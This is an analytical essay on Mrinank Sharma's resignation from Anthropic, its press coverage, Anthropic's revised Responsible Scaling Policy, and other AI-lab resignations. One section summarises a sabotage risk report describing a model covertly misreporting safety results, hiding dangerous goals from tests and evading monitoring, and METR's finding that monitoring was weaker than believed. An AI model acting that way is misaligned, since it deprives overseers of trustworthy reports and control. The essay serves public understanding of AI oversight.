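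But the same article described Sharma's letter as a choice of "integrity over staying inside the machine". That description implies criticism of the job or the company, even if he accuses nobody of a particular act.

South First made a better-supported point about timing. The day after Sharma posted the letter, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model, might sabotage its developers' work or decisions in ways that could later lead to catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". South First found no public evidence that the resignation had prompted the report, though to an outsider it could look like a hurried reply. It pointed out that Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5.

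PC Gamer and Gizmodo were less patient, and both used the word "vagueposting", which means hinting online at something dramatic without giving the facts. Gizmodo wrote that Sharma had expressed deep concern for "… something". PC Gamer said this might be the first time it had thought someone should have used ChatGPT to write a letter. It also quoted an X user who saw "main character energy (and footnotes)" in the letter and pointed out that a person can quit in a single sentence.

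Landymore found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". He suggested that resignations in the AI industry are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, or for a new company that promises to be safer, and that a few loaded hints are enough to produce headlines.

The letter was vague to the public, as critics complained, though it may have been clearer to colleagues who had read Sharma's two internal documents. Gizmodo overstated the vagueness a little when it wrote that he "doesn't name those perils", since the sentence it had just quoted mentions both AI and bioweapons.

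Self-promotion is a much weaker explanation. Landymore conceded that if Sharma had an angle, it didn't seem to have much to do with the AI industry. Sharma also accepted none of the invitations from podcasts and news programmes that he mentioned in the Substack note, and someone trying to build a following would probably have accepted at least one.

flyingpenguin, a blog about computer security, made a more serious objection. Sharma had said he wanted to devote himself to courageous speech, and the blog defined that as "the specific true thing that costs you something". By this standard he had gone about it backwards. He gave up a position from which he could have said something specific, offered only generalities as he left, and then proposed to study how to say things that matter. The blog contrasted him with Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, who named the company,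 explained what it did and accepted the consequences. It even read the poem at the end of the letter, about a thread other people can't see, as "a confession" that Sharma had kept his concerns hidden.

The objection is right that neither regulators nor the public learned anything they could act on. But flyingpenguin also wrote that Sharma "refused" to show anyone his concerns. The confidentiality footnote contradicts that, because in it he says he would like to share the two documents. A critic could still argue that he should have risked a lawsuit or criticised something that was already public, but either is harder to demand of someone than not being secretive.

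Despite its mockery, flyingpenguin blamed Anthropic more than Sharma. It argued that the company had reduced safety to whether Claude would answer dangerous questions and had hired academics to study that. It wrote that security professionals instead assume a system has already been broken into and work backwards from the failure. This has some merit as a criticism of how AI companies divide up their work, but it gives too little credit to Sharma's team, which invited hundreds of outsiders to attack its defences and offered to pay those who succeeded. Sharma's letter also makes a different complaint, about pressure on people's values, and nothing in it suggests he thought his research had addressed the wrong threat.

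### The footnote that reporters skipped

Ten of the accounts discussed here leave out the confidentiality footnote: CNN, Axios, Semafor, Global News, South First, Tech Brew, PC Gamer, Gizmodo, Landymore and flyingpenguin. Some of the writers had clearly noticed the notes. Tech Brew, for instance, called the letter "complete with footnotes".

Omitting the footnote matters most for the charge of vagueposting. Someone who reads only the body of the letter sees Sharma hint at a problem and leave. In the footnote, he says he had described the problem at length for Anthropic and was not free to publish what he wrote. This doesn't prove that the documents contain anything alarming, but a writer who calls the letter empty should mention that he claimed to have written a fuller version.

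It also left the impression that all the notes were as eccentric as the one recommending Temple's *First Principles and First Values*. PC Gamer, Gizmodo and Landymore all picked out that note, which is understandable, since the book's subtitle mentions forty-two propositions on "CosmoErotic Humanism". PC Gamer described this philosophy as a new global mythology "about how all you need is love, man". Gizmodo was more careful, and fairly summarised the book's proposed new story as one in which human evolution is part of the "Love Story of the Universe".

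The book's warning that technology is advancing faster than wisdom is the part closest to Sharma's letter. A reader can accept that warning without accepting the book's metaphysics, though its language is easy to joke about.

Gizmodo and Landymore both reported allegations of sexual misconduct against Marc Gafni, one of the main writers behind the Temple pseudonym. Gizmodo added that his former movement, Jewish Renewal, had banned him, and Landymore wrote that people had accused him of sexually exploiting his followers. Neither article reports a court finding against him.

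These are serious allegations, and the reporters had good reason to mention them to anyone who might read the book on Sharma's recommendation. But neither the allegations nor the book's philosophy has any bearing on whether people at Anthropic faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma recommended the book as a resource on world crises, and he based his claims about Anthropic on his own experience of working there.

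### Did he leave to write poetry?

Some outlets simply reported that Sharma had left for poetry. Elliott, writing for the British radio station LBC, wrote that Sharma had quit his job "to write poetry" and had announced that he was taking a degree in it, though Sharma had written only that he hoped "to explore" one. NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* used the phrase "surprising reason" for the departure in its headline and noted that he mentioned neither burnout nor a new job offer.

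The poems, the Zen saying and the plans for coaching and group work all support this, and a man with these interests could easily have grown tired of testing classifiers. The Temple book fits too, since it aims to change the world by changing the stories people tell about value, which is closer to a writer's work than an engineer's.

But a wish to change careers doesn't explain why he wrote about pressure. He also thought poetry could contribute to the development of technology, so he evidently didn't see it as an escape from technology. Axios was more accurate in reporting that he was leaving "in part" to write.

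Tech Brew compared Sharma's plan to become invisible and study poetry to Einstein's remorse over his part in creating the atomic bomb, and his remark that he would have become a watchmaker had he known. The comparison is misleading because Sharma expresses no regret about anything he built. He lists his work with pride, and most of it was meant to make AI less dangerous.

### The joke about his shares

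After quoting Sharma's plan to become invisible, PC Gamer wrote, "Who knows, maybe his stocks just vested or something." Shares vest when an employee gains the right to keep them, usually after working for a set time.

PC Gamer offered no evidence, and nothing public shows how many shares Sharma held, whether they had vested or whether he sold any. He may well have been rich, given Anthropic's valuation and the share sale it was arranging for some staff that month, but no report connects him with the sale.

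If Sharma had become rich, that would explain how he could afford to leave without another job lined up, but not why he wanted to leave. It also wouldn't make what he wrote about pressure any less true. Any shares he still held would have given him a reason to go easy on Anthropic, because a damaging accusation might have lowered their value. Money could therefore explain why the letter was mild just as well as why he wrote it.

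More is known about Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Coxon brought this up to answer people who think warnings about powerful AI are advertising, telling Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Sharma has made no such disclosure, so nobody can rule out a financial interest. But his letter would have been poor advertising, because it doesn't mention Claude.

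### One alarm among several

General news outlets mostly presented the letter as one story among several. CNN opened its article with Sharma's warning and described a "wave" of researchers and executives leaving AI companies, some of whom thought their employers were moving too fast and playing down the technology's flaws. Global News and Tech Brew covered the week in much the same way. A University of Virginia author, who said they tried "not to be too alarmist about these things", put Sharma first in a list of headlines in *One week in AI safety* (2026).

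Sharma belongs in the list in one respect, since he led a safety research team and left with a warning. But the other departures had little in common with his or with one another. Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI left with what Tech Brew called "amicable-sounding farewells", and CNN couldn't establish why. Both articles also included a safety executive whom OpenAI had fired in January.

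Axios also included people who weren't leaving their jobs. An OpenAI employee had written that he finally felt the "existential threat" of AI, and an entrepreneur's post about its effect on jobs had drawn 56 million views in 36 hours. Axios connected the warnings to evidence that new models could build complex products by themselves and improve their own work. That evidence may have worried some of the others, but the difficulties Sharma described began much earlier.

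In an editorial on the week's departures, The Guardian (2026) argued that safety researchers had quit "warning that firms chasing profits are sidelining safety", and called for regulation. This describes Hitzig reasonably well. If the editorial was also referring to Sharma, it added the profit motive, because he never says where the pressure comes from.

Sharma's remark would be more credible if people at different companies had independently described the same pressure. Hitzig came closest, writing in a passage that Tech Brew quoted that OpenAI was building an economic engine that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". That supports the idea that such pressure exists in the industry, but she was describing OpenAI's advertising business, and Anthropic had just run commercials promising to keep adverts out of Claude. The other warnings in the wave add very little. CNN acknowledged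 that Sharma's letter "made only vague references to Anthropic".

The number of people who saw the letter isn't evidence for it either. Lichtenberg made this point in September, when Coxon's warning reached a far larger audience than Sharma's. He drew on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it repeated, whatever the evidence. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one.

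Public mood may also have helped the letter spread. Lichtenberg noted that three sets of polling and tracking data showed Americans turning against new data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. People already uneasy about the AI industry would have been more willing to share a warning from inside it, though worrying about a nearby data centre is very different from worrying about the metacrisis.

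### Specialists and sympathisers

Few named AI safety researchers seem to have said publicly what they thought of the letter, which is one of the clearest differences from Coxon's resignation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that Coxon's case differed from earlier ones because he had the public support of key staff still at Anthropic.

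Sharma had made that kind of support difficult because he gave other researchers no technical claim to check and no estimate of risk to agree or disagree with. He also worried about a whole set of world crises, which makes the letter an awkward fit for people who think advanced AI is by far the most urgent danger. Michal Podlewski, a reader quoted by PC Gamer, joked that the AI safety resignation letter was "now a distinct literary genre" with enough material for an anthology.

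Sharma's defenders are easier to find among his own readers. A commenter under the Substack note wished him a gentle silence and praised "people who've been close enough to the truth to see clearly" and who are brave enough to walk away. This reader thought leaving was itself courageous and the explanation could wait until he was ready to write, whereas flyingpenguin thought courage required the explanation. Both assumed that Sharma had seen something important at Anthropic. He may have, but neither had any evidence beyond the letter.

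## Do events at Anthropic bear out what he said about pressure?

The public record supports what Sharma said outright in the values passage. People at Anthropic were under strong pressure to put safety second, and some have since described it. It is less clear whether they gave in. The best evidence that they did came two weeks after he left, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. But the company later refused the US military's terms for using Claude and lost government contracts over it.

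Sharma was describing the period from August 2023 to February 2026, but most of the useful evidence is from after he left. A decision in November 2026 can show how Anthropic behaves under pressure, but not how it behaved while he worked there.

### Who else has described the pressure?

Holden Karnofsky has given the account closest to Sharma's. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and he led the writing of the version released on 24 February 2026.

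Karnofsky saw no way to have the required protections ready in time, so under the earlier rules the company would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had reached one of the next danger thresholds. He wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

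Karnofsky, a second insider writing about part of the same period, described pressure on the judgements that safety depends on. He also reported that people had resisted it, whereas Sharma left open whether they had. The two men may have wanted different remedies, though. Karnofsky blamed the pressure partly on the rules, which were so burdensome to trigger that everyone had a reason to avoid doing so, and he wanted to loosen them. Judging by the title of his second document, Sharma wanted more transparency and accountability. Karnofsky also had some reason to emphasise the pressure, since it supported the change he was defending.

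In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development deliberately. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei, Kaplan and at least two other co-founders signed it, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories were arguing for government action, and their subject was the speed of research, which is narrower than Sharma's "what matters most". But together with Amodei's remarks on commercial pressure in February, the statement leaves little doubt that the pressure exists.

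Pressure can also come from employees' chance of becoming rich. One job applicant told Axios that an Anthropic interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Two former employees said the question was not always part of the interview, though posts by candidates suggest that interviewers were using it in 2025. Its use suggests that Anthropic thinks money might affect its staff's judgement. Another source said Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Financial pressure would fit Sharma's remark that he had seen the difficulty in himself as well as in the organisation, though he never mentions money.

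### Gulf money and defence work

The Decoder's examples of Anthropic's compromises before the letter included taking money from authoritarian regimes, in practice investors from the Gulf states, and working with the US Department of Defense and Palantir. Both show pressure, because training leading models costs billions of dollars and a company that turns away rich investors or large customers leaves them to its rivals.

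Whether Anthropic was giving in depends on what its values were. Amodei has written that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone who believes that can work with the American military without betraying any principle. Taking money from an autocracy is harder to reconcile with that belief. Owning shares in Anthropic lets a government profit from the technology and perhaps gain some influence over the company, although it doesn't give the government the ability to build Claude. The investment is therefore the better example of Anthropic compromising a principle, though The Decoder doesn't cite any promise that Anthropic broke by accepting it.

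### The sabotage report of 10 February

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published the day after Sharma posted the letter, covers harm a model might do from inside an organisation that relies on it. For example, a model helping with safety research might slightly misreport its results, task after task, until the company trusted a safeguard that the model could get round. The cause could be a dangerous goal or an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting.

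Anthropic's argument has four parts:

1. Models trained in its usual way are unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently. Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor, which many people had used for serious work without exposing such a goal.
2. Tests of Opus 4.6 itself found no evidence of one.
3. The model is very unlikely to be good enough at deception to have hidden one from those tests.
4. It has limited ability to reason in ways its developers can't follow or to carry out long, complicated plans, so it would have trouble doing serious damage while the company monitors it.

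Anthropic didn't think any one of the first three was enough by itself. It also admitted that its case was weaker against a model that behaves dangerously only in a few particular situations. After considering eight ways sabotage might happen, it put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

The report bears on Sharma's remark because a threshold in the RSP required Anthropic to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that it could not. But in an update on its policy page the same day, which South First quoted, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

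Subjective judgements are where pressure can do the most harm, because people who badly need a "no" will find it easier to reach one. The admission therefore shows how pressure could have affected a safety decision at Anthropic, at about the time Sharma was leaving. But the company had already committed to writing its sabotage reports to the standard it would have to meet if a model did cross the threshold. That gave it less to gain from a convenient answer. (It still judged for itself whether the report met the standard.)

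South First was right that the report's timing isn't evidence that Anthropic was replying to Sharma, since the company had already promised such reports. Anthropic also said in the technical document released with Opus 4.6 on 5 February, four days before he posted the letter, that it had prepared this report and would publish it shortly after the launch. Even if Sharma had given notice by then, a company wouldn't write some fifty pages of technical argument, get them through review and choose what to redact because a team leader was leaving.

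### What Anthropic's pause commitment said

A more serious test of Sharma's claim came on 24 February, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect and withdrew an earlier promise. That promise dated from the first version of the policy in September 2023, the month after Sharma joined, so it had been in place for almost all his time at the company.

In that first version, Anthropic committed to pause the development of larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". For example, if a new model could help someone produce a new kind of biological weapon, and Anthropic couldn't yet prevent people from misusing or stealing it, the company would have had to pause until it could.

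There was an escape clause, which GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has traced through the different versions. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global disaster. The second version, from October 2024, was broader. Anthropic might lower its own protections if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones. It would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

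Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. By itself, Anthropic will keep its existing protections, including defences at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It will also publish the Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. As GovAI explains, the old policy started from a high standard that Anthropic could lower if its rivals didn't match it, while the new one starts from a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if they do, or if it has a clear lead.

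### Why did Anthropic drop it?

Anthropic's explanation is that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, makes the same argument but says this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, the company loosened the rule because it expected the rule to become too burdensome later, not because it wanted to release a particular model.

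Karnofsky also thought that the RSP worked best when it set a demanding goal that people could reach, and his main example was the defence against jailbreaks. Researchers had made Constitutional Classifiers a priority largely because of the policy. Many other parts of the company then had to cooperate by fitting the classifiers into the product, dealing with annoyed customers and deciding who deserved an exemption. He suspected that without a public goal, only some people would have cared about the defence, and the protection would have been weak.

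On this account, the old RSP pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction from the pressure Sharma described, and his team's best-known work was among the policy's successes.

Karnofsky thought Anthropic might need to reach the next level, protecting its models from state-backed hackers, in about two years. He believed it could do so in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. He found that a goal nobody expected to reach didn't create urgency and tempted people to argue that it didn't apply yet. He also expected a long period in which the company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince anyone else that they were dangerous. If Anthropic stopped then, he thought, it would look alarmist and its rivals would benefit. He accepted that pausing alone might someday be right, but he didn't want the company to promise it in advance.

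### Did it break a promise?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued on 1 April, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had broken promises in its old policy that people had partly relied on when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. He credited Anthropic for announcing the change openly, because he thought breaking the commitment quietly just before a launch would have been worse.

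He had good evidence that employees had encouraged them to. Evan Hubinger, now Anthropic's alignment science lead, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused people who doubted it of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Some had told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic later changed that protection from a requirement to a recommendation.

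The company's defenders correctly reply that the RSP always allowed for revisions. Mowshowitz answers that "commitment" is then a misleading word for what it contained. In a second post two days later, he added that the new policy has no test that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its arguments for safety are good enough.

He is right about the promise, since Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and then removed that commitment. But Karnofsky may be right that keeping it would have done more harm than good. Habryka thought both that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should answer for having made the promise. GovAI's researchers viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause,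 and they preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They still expected the change to make the release of a dangerous model more likely.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, which makes this the closest thing in the public record to a company yielding to pressure. Karnofsky would deny that anyone set aside what matters most. He thinks Anthropic should balance safety against its business needs, because a company that can't compete won't have much influence over how others behave. But for an employee who had joined because of the pause commitment, the change would have been a large concession.

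Safety researchers inside Anthropic didn't all see the new policy as a surrender. Sam Bowman, one of the three colleagues to whom Sharma read the Mary Oliver poem, defended it as an attempt to find the firm commitments with "the most leverage" in a worse political climate than the company had expected. He called that misjudgement sad. He and Sharma worked on similar problems and knew each other well, but they could have disagreed about whether the policy was a surrender.

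### Were Sharma's documents about the RSP?

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Sharma left, so the discussions overlapped with almost all of Sharma's time leading the safeguards research team. The team's work was central to the policy's main success, and he very likely knew about the proposal.

The title *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds* would suit a paper on this subject, because Karnofsky expected a long period of uncertainty. *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability* could also be relevant, because version 3 relies more on reports and less on fixed limits.

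But no public source links either document to the RSP, and Sharma doesn't mention the policy in the letter. Even if one of the documents was about the RSP, he could have been arguing for or against the change. A disagreement that began halfway through his time at Anthropic also can't explain everything he had seen "throughout" that time.

### METR's review of the safeguards

Without the pause commitment, more depends on how good Anthropic's risk reports are. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined part of one in October 2026. METR had worked with Karnofsky in 2023 to develop the idea of policies like the RSP, so it wasn't hostile to the general approach.

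METR (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. But it attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of what the models could do, which disappear as models improve, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

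METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also concluded from examples left out of the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's report doesn't prove that safety work had lost out to commercial work. A company that denied its safety teams resources might well get a report like this, but so might one that gave them everything they asked for, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that an advanced model has no hidden dangerous goals. The finding about monitoring is more awkward for Anthropic, since monitoring is ordinary engineering and the public had a better impression of it than METR did. But METR was judging the quality of the safeguards, not whether anyone had put pressure on the people who built them. The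 report is also weak evidence about Sharma's time at Anthropic, because it covers July 2026, five months after he left.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's defence work later produced the clearest public case of the company resisting pressure. The US military wanted a deal that would let the government use Anthropic's technology without restrictions. Anthropic refused and lost government contracts as a result, according to Axios. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had insisted on limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and on mass surveillance inside the United States. He was writing about the confrontation by 1 April, less than two months after Sharma left.

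In this case, a powerful customer asked Anthropic to give up a principle, and Anthropic accepted a loss instead. Axios cautioned that the refusal may not have hurt revenue overall, since Claude reached first place in the US app store after the dispute. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on those downloads when it refused, and if it expected to lose money, they don't make the decision any less principled.

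Mowshowitz said Anthropic deserved "meaningful points" for the stand, even from readers who thought it unwise. He trusts a company more when it takes a stand now than when it promises to take one later, and he saw no reason to expect Anthropic to set equally firm limits on the questions he considers most important, such as whether to let AI systems automate AI research.

A company that turns down a customer loses that customer's business, but one that slows its research could lose ground to every rival at once, without knowing for how long. Anthropic could be very good at resisting the first kind of pressure and much worse at resisting the second, and Sharma doesn't say which he had seen.

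### The six-week delay

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 is better evidence about the second. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model better against theft. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to other projects, including alignment.

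Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model how quickly AI might advance, thought the delay would make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median estimate of two to three days' difference, which he thought was slightly too low. Only the large training run has to wait, and Anthropic's other research continues.

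Lifland was more impressed by a second measure, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. He estimated that if the company kept this up as AI began to speed up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

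These estimates are of the delay's effect on the world. To judge whether Anthropic resisted pressure, it would be more useful to know what the delay cost the company, which could be a lot even if the effect on the world was small. There is no public estimate of that cost, but Amodei evidently thought it was real. Anthropic had only just listed its shares, and new investors don't usually welcome news that the next product will be late.

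In April, Mowshowitz had written that if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly", he would have been wrong about the new policy and would admit it publicly. The six-week delay probably falls short of what he meant. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, which is a fair summary of the year. But no rule in the RSP forced Anthropic to wait, so the delay does count against the view that it would never slow down without a binding rule.

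### What would have counted against the letter?

Sharma wrote about pressure to set aside what matters most, a statement vague enough to fit almost anything that happened later. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had dropped its best-known safety promise and cited competition as the reason, which made the letter easy to read as a prophecy by December 2026. People would also have quoted the letter if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and they could still quote it after the company refused, as evidence of how much pressure it was under.

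One way to avoid this is to ask how much more likely an event would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In odds form,

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

where $G$ is the claim that people at Anthropic repeatedly gave in to pressure during Sharma's time, and $E$ is a later event such as the new RSP. Suppose a reader starts at even odds. They think the company had an 80% chance of dropping the pause commitment if people had been giving in, and a 60% chance if they hadn't, since Karnofsky's arguments would have had some force even at a company that had never bent. The odds then move from 1:1 to 4:3, which takes the reader from 50% to about 57%. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why an event that looks like a vindication may justify only a small change of mind.

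Karnofsky's account is more useful evidence that pressure existed, because he was defending the company and could easily have written that its risk assessments were free of such influence. If he and several other safety staff had written that, Sharma's claim about constant pressure would have looked much weaker.

Events could also have counted against the suspicion that people gave in to pressure. Anthropic could have reached one of its thresholds without the required protections and paused, as it had promised. It could have debated Karnofsky's proposal for a year and rejected it. METR could have found that the company's monitoring was better than outsiders believed. None of this happened, though the occasion for a pause may never have arisen, since Anthropic maintained that its models hadn't reached the thresholds that would have forced one.

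Anthropic did refuse the military's terms, and the November delay did happen. If a deal with the Pentagon would have been proof that Anthropic gives in to pressure, the refusal is evidence that it sometimes doesn't.

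## How does the letter compare with other public resignations?

Sharma's letter was milder and less specific than most of the best-known public resignations from AI companies. Jan Leike and Zoë Hitzig each made a specific accusation against OpenAI, and Shaya Zarkesh later made one against Anthropic. But the resignation with by far the greatest effect, Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, also gave little detail. Colleagues backed Coxon within about a day, and he was writing for a public that had grown uneasy about AI. Those circumstances probably explain more of the difference in effect than how much detail each writer gave.

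### Two complaints about OpenAI

Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment project, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, the same month as Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. In a post that Lichtenberg quoted, Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

This is a stronger charge than Sharma's, because Leike wrote that OpenAI had already put safety second, and he identified what had displaced it.

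Leike joined Anthropic that same month. In 2024, a safety researcher who lost faith in OpenAI could move to Anthropic, a rival with a better reputation. Sharma was leaving Anthropic itself, and he announced no plan to join another company.

Hitzig had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years when she resigned in a New York Times essay on 11 February 2026, two days after Sharma's post. She objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their "medical fears, their relationship problems, their beliefs about God and the afterlife", as CNN quoted her, because they thought it had no ulterior motive. A company that sells advertising has a reason to use such a record to influence people. Hitzig warned that this could happen in "ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

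Her worry was close to the subject of Sharma's last research project, on disempowerment, but she tied it to OpenAI's decision about one product. OpenAI could defend or change that decision, and a regulator could investigate it. Sharma's remark about pressure did not identify a specific decision that a company or regulator could examine.

### Coxon's warning

Coxon was a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, so his job was to make models more capable, whereas Sharma's had been to make them safer. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He meant AI that far exceeds human abilities and can build still better versions of itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that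 he was leaving the industry altogether.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced a passage in which he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private.

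Coxon's language was much more alarming than Sharma's, but on one point he accused Anthropic of less. Sharma had written about something he had repeatedly seen, while Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon worried about what would come next, because a company "under pressure to race" has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models.

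Coxon may have seen little because he had not been at Anthropic long. Reports of how long conflict:

- Fortune (2026) carried a story saying he had "spent three years doing research at both Anthropic and OpenAI", which a reader could take to mean three years at each.
- TechSpot (2026) had him moving from OpenAI to Anthropic in July 2026, about two months before he resigned.
- Coxon himself told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months.

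The best figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic is four months, which he gave himself. It fits his statement that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, since Anthropic employees have to stay six months for that. The three-year figure covers his time at both companies. He therefore joined around May 2026, about three months after Sharma left, so he can't confirm or contradict what Sharma saw.

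Leaving cost Coxon his unvested Anthropic equity, though he kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had some money riding on the industry.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that Common Dreams summarised. He found its safety work earnest but concluded that no company could be trusted to develop AI responsibly. Leike had made the same move two years earlier.

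Before resigning, Coxon talked to many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's course was dangerous. He told TIME that they stayed out of fatalism, in an interview The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. They thought the race would go on without them, so the best they could do was focus on making their own work as safe as possible. This is one way people can fail to act on their values without anyone ordering them to, and it may be part of what Sharma had in mind.

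Sharma did not ask for anything, but Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to "take this moment to call for different conditions". At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up the use of powerful internal models to develop their successors.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, agreed that AI might kill everyone. He added that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg counted Benton among Anthropic's safety researchers, but he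 had left the company in late August.

Hubinger and Marks mostly confirmed how dangerous people at Anthropic think AI is, and how far they are from knowing how to control it. Neither clearly endorsed the charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and Hubinger's phrase "trying its best" suggests that he disagreed. Marks came closest to Sharma's complaint when he mentioned commercial pressure, but he was explaining why companies build a dangerous technology at all, while Sharma was writing about what happens to people's values as they work on it.

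### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the fullest criticism of Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, trained models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing the letter. He overlapped with Sharma at the company for about sixteen months, so unlike Coxon, he was describing partly the same period.

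(The letter bears the date 26 November 2026, with an update on 1 December. It mentions the delay to Anthropic's next training run, which Amodei announced on 30 November, so at least that passage probably comes from the update.)

Zarkesh started from the belief that had drawn him to Anthropic, that the world is better off if people who understand AI's dangers build it. If so, there is an altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead, and it becomes easier to justify compromising on safety to stay there. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might let the company fall behind.

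He traced this through Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to regard progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He gave two examples of safety policies the company had abandoned because of competition. They were the pause commitment and a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company does not store a business customer's conversations.

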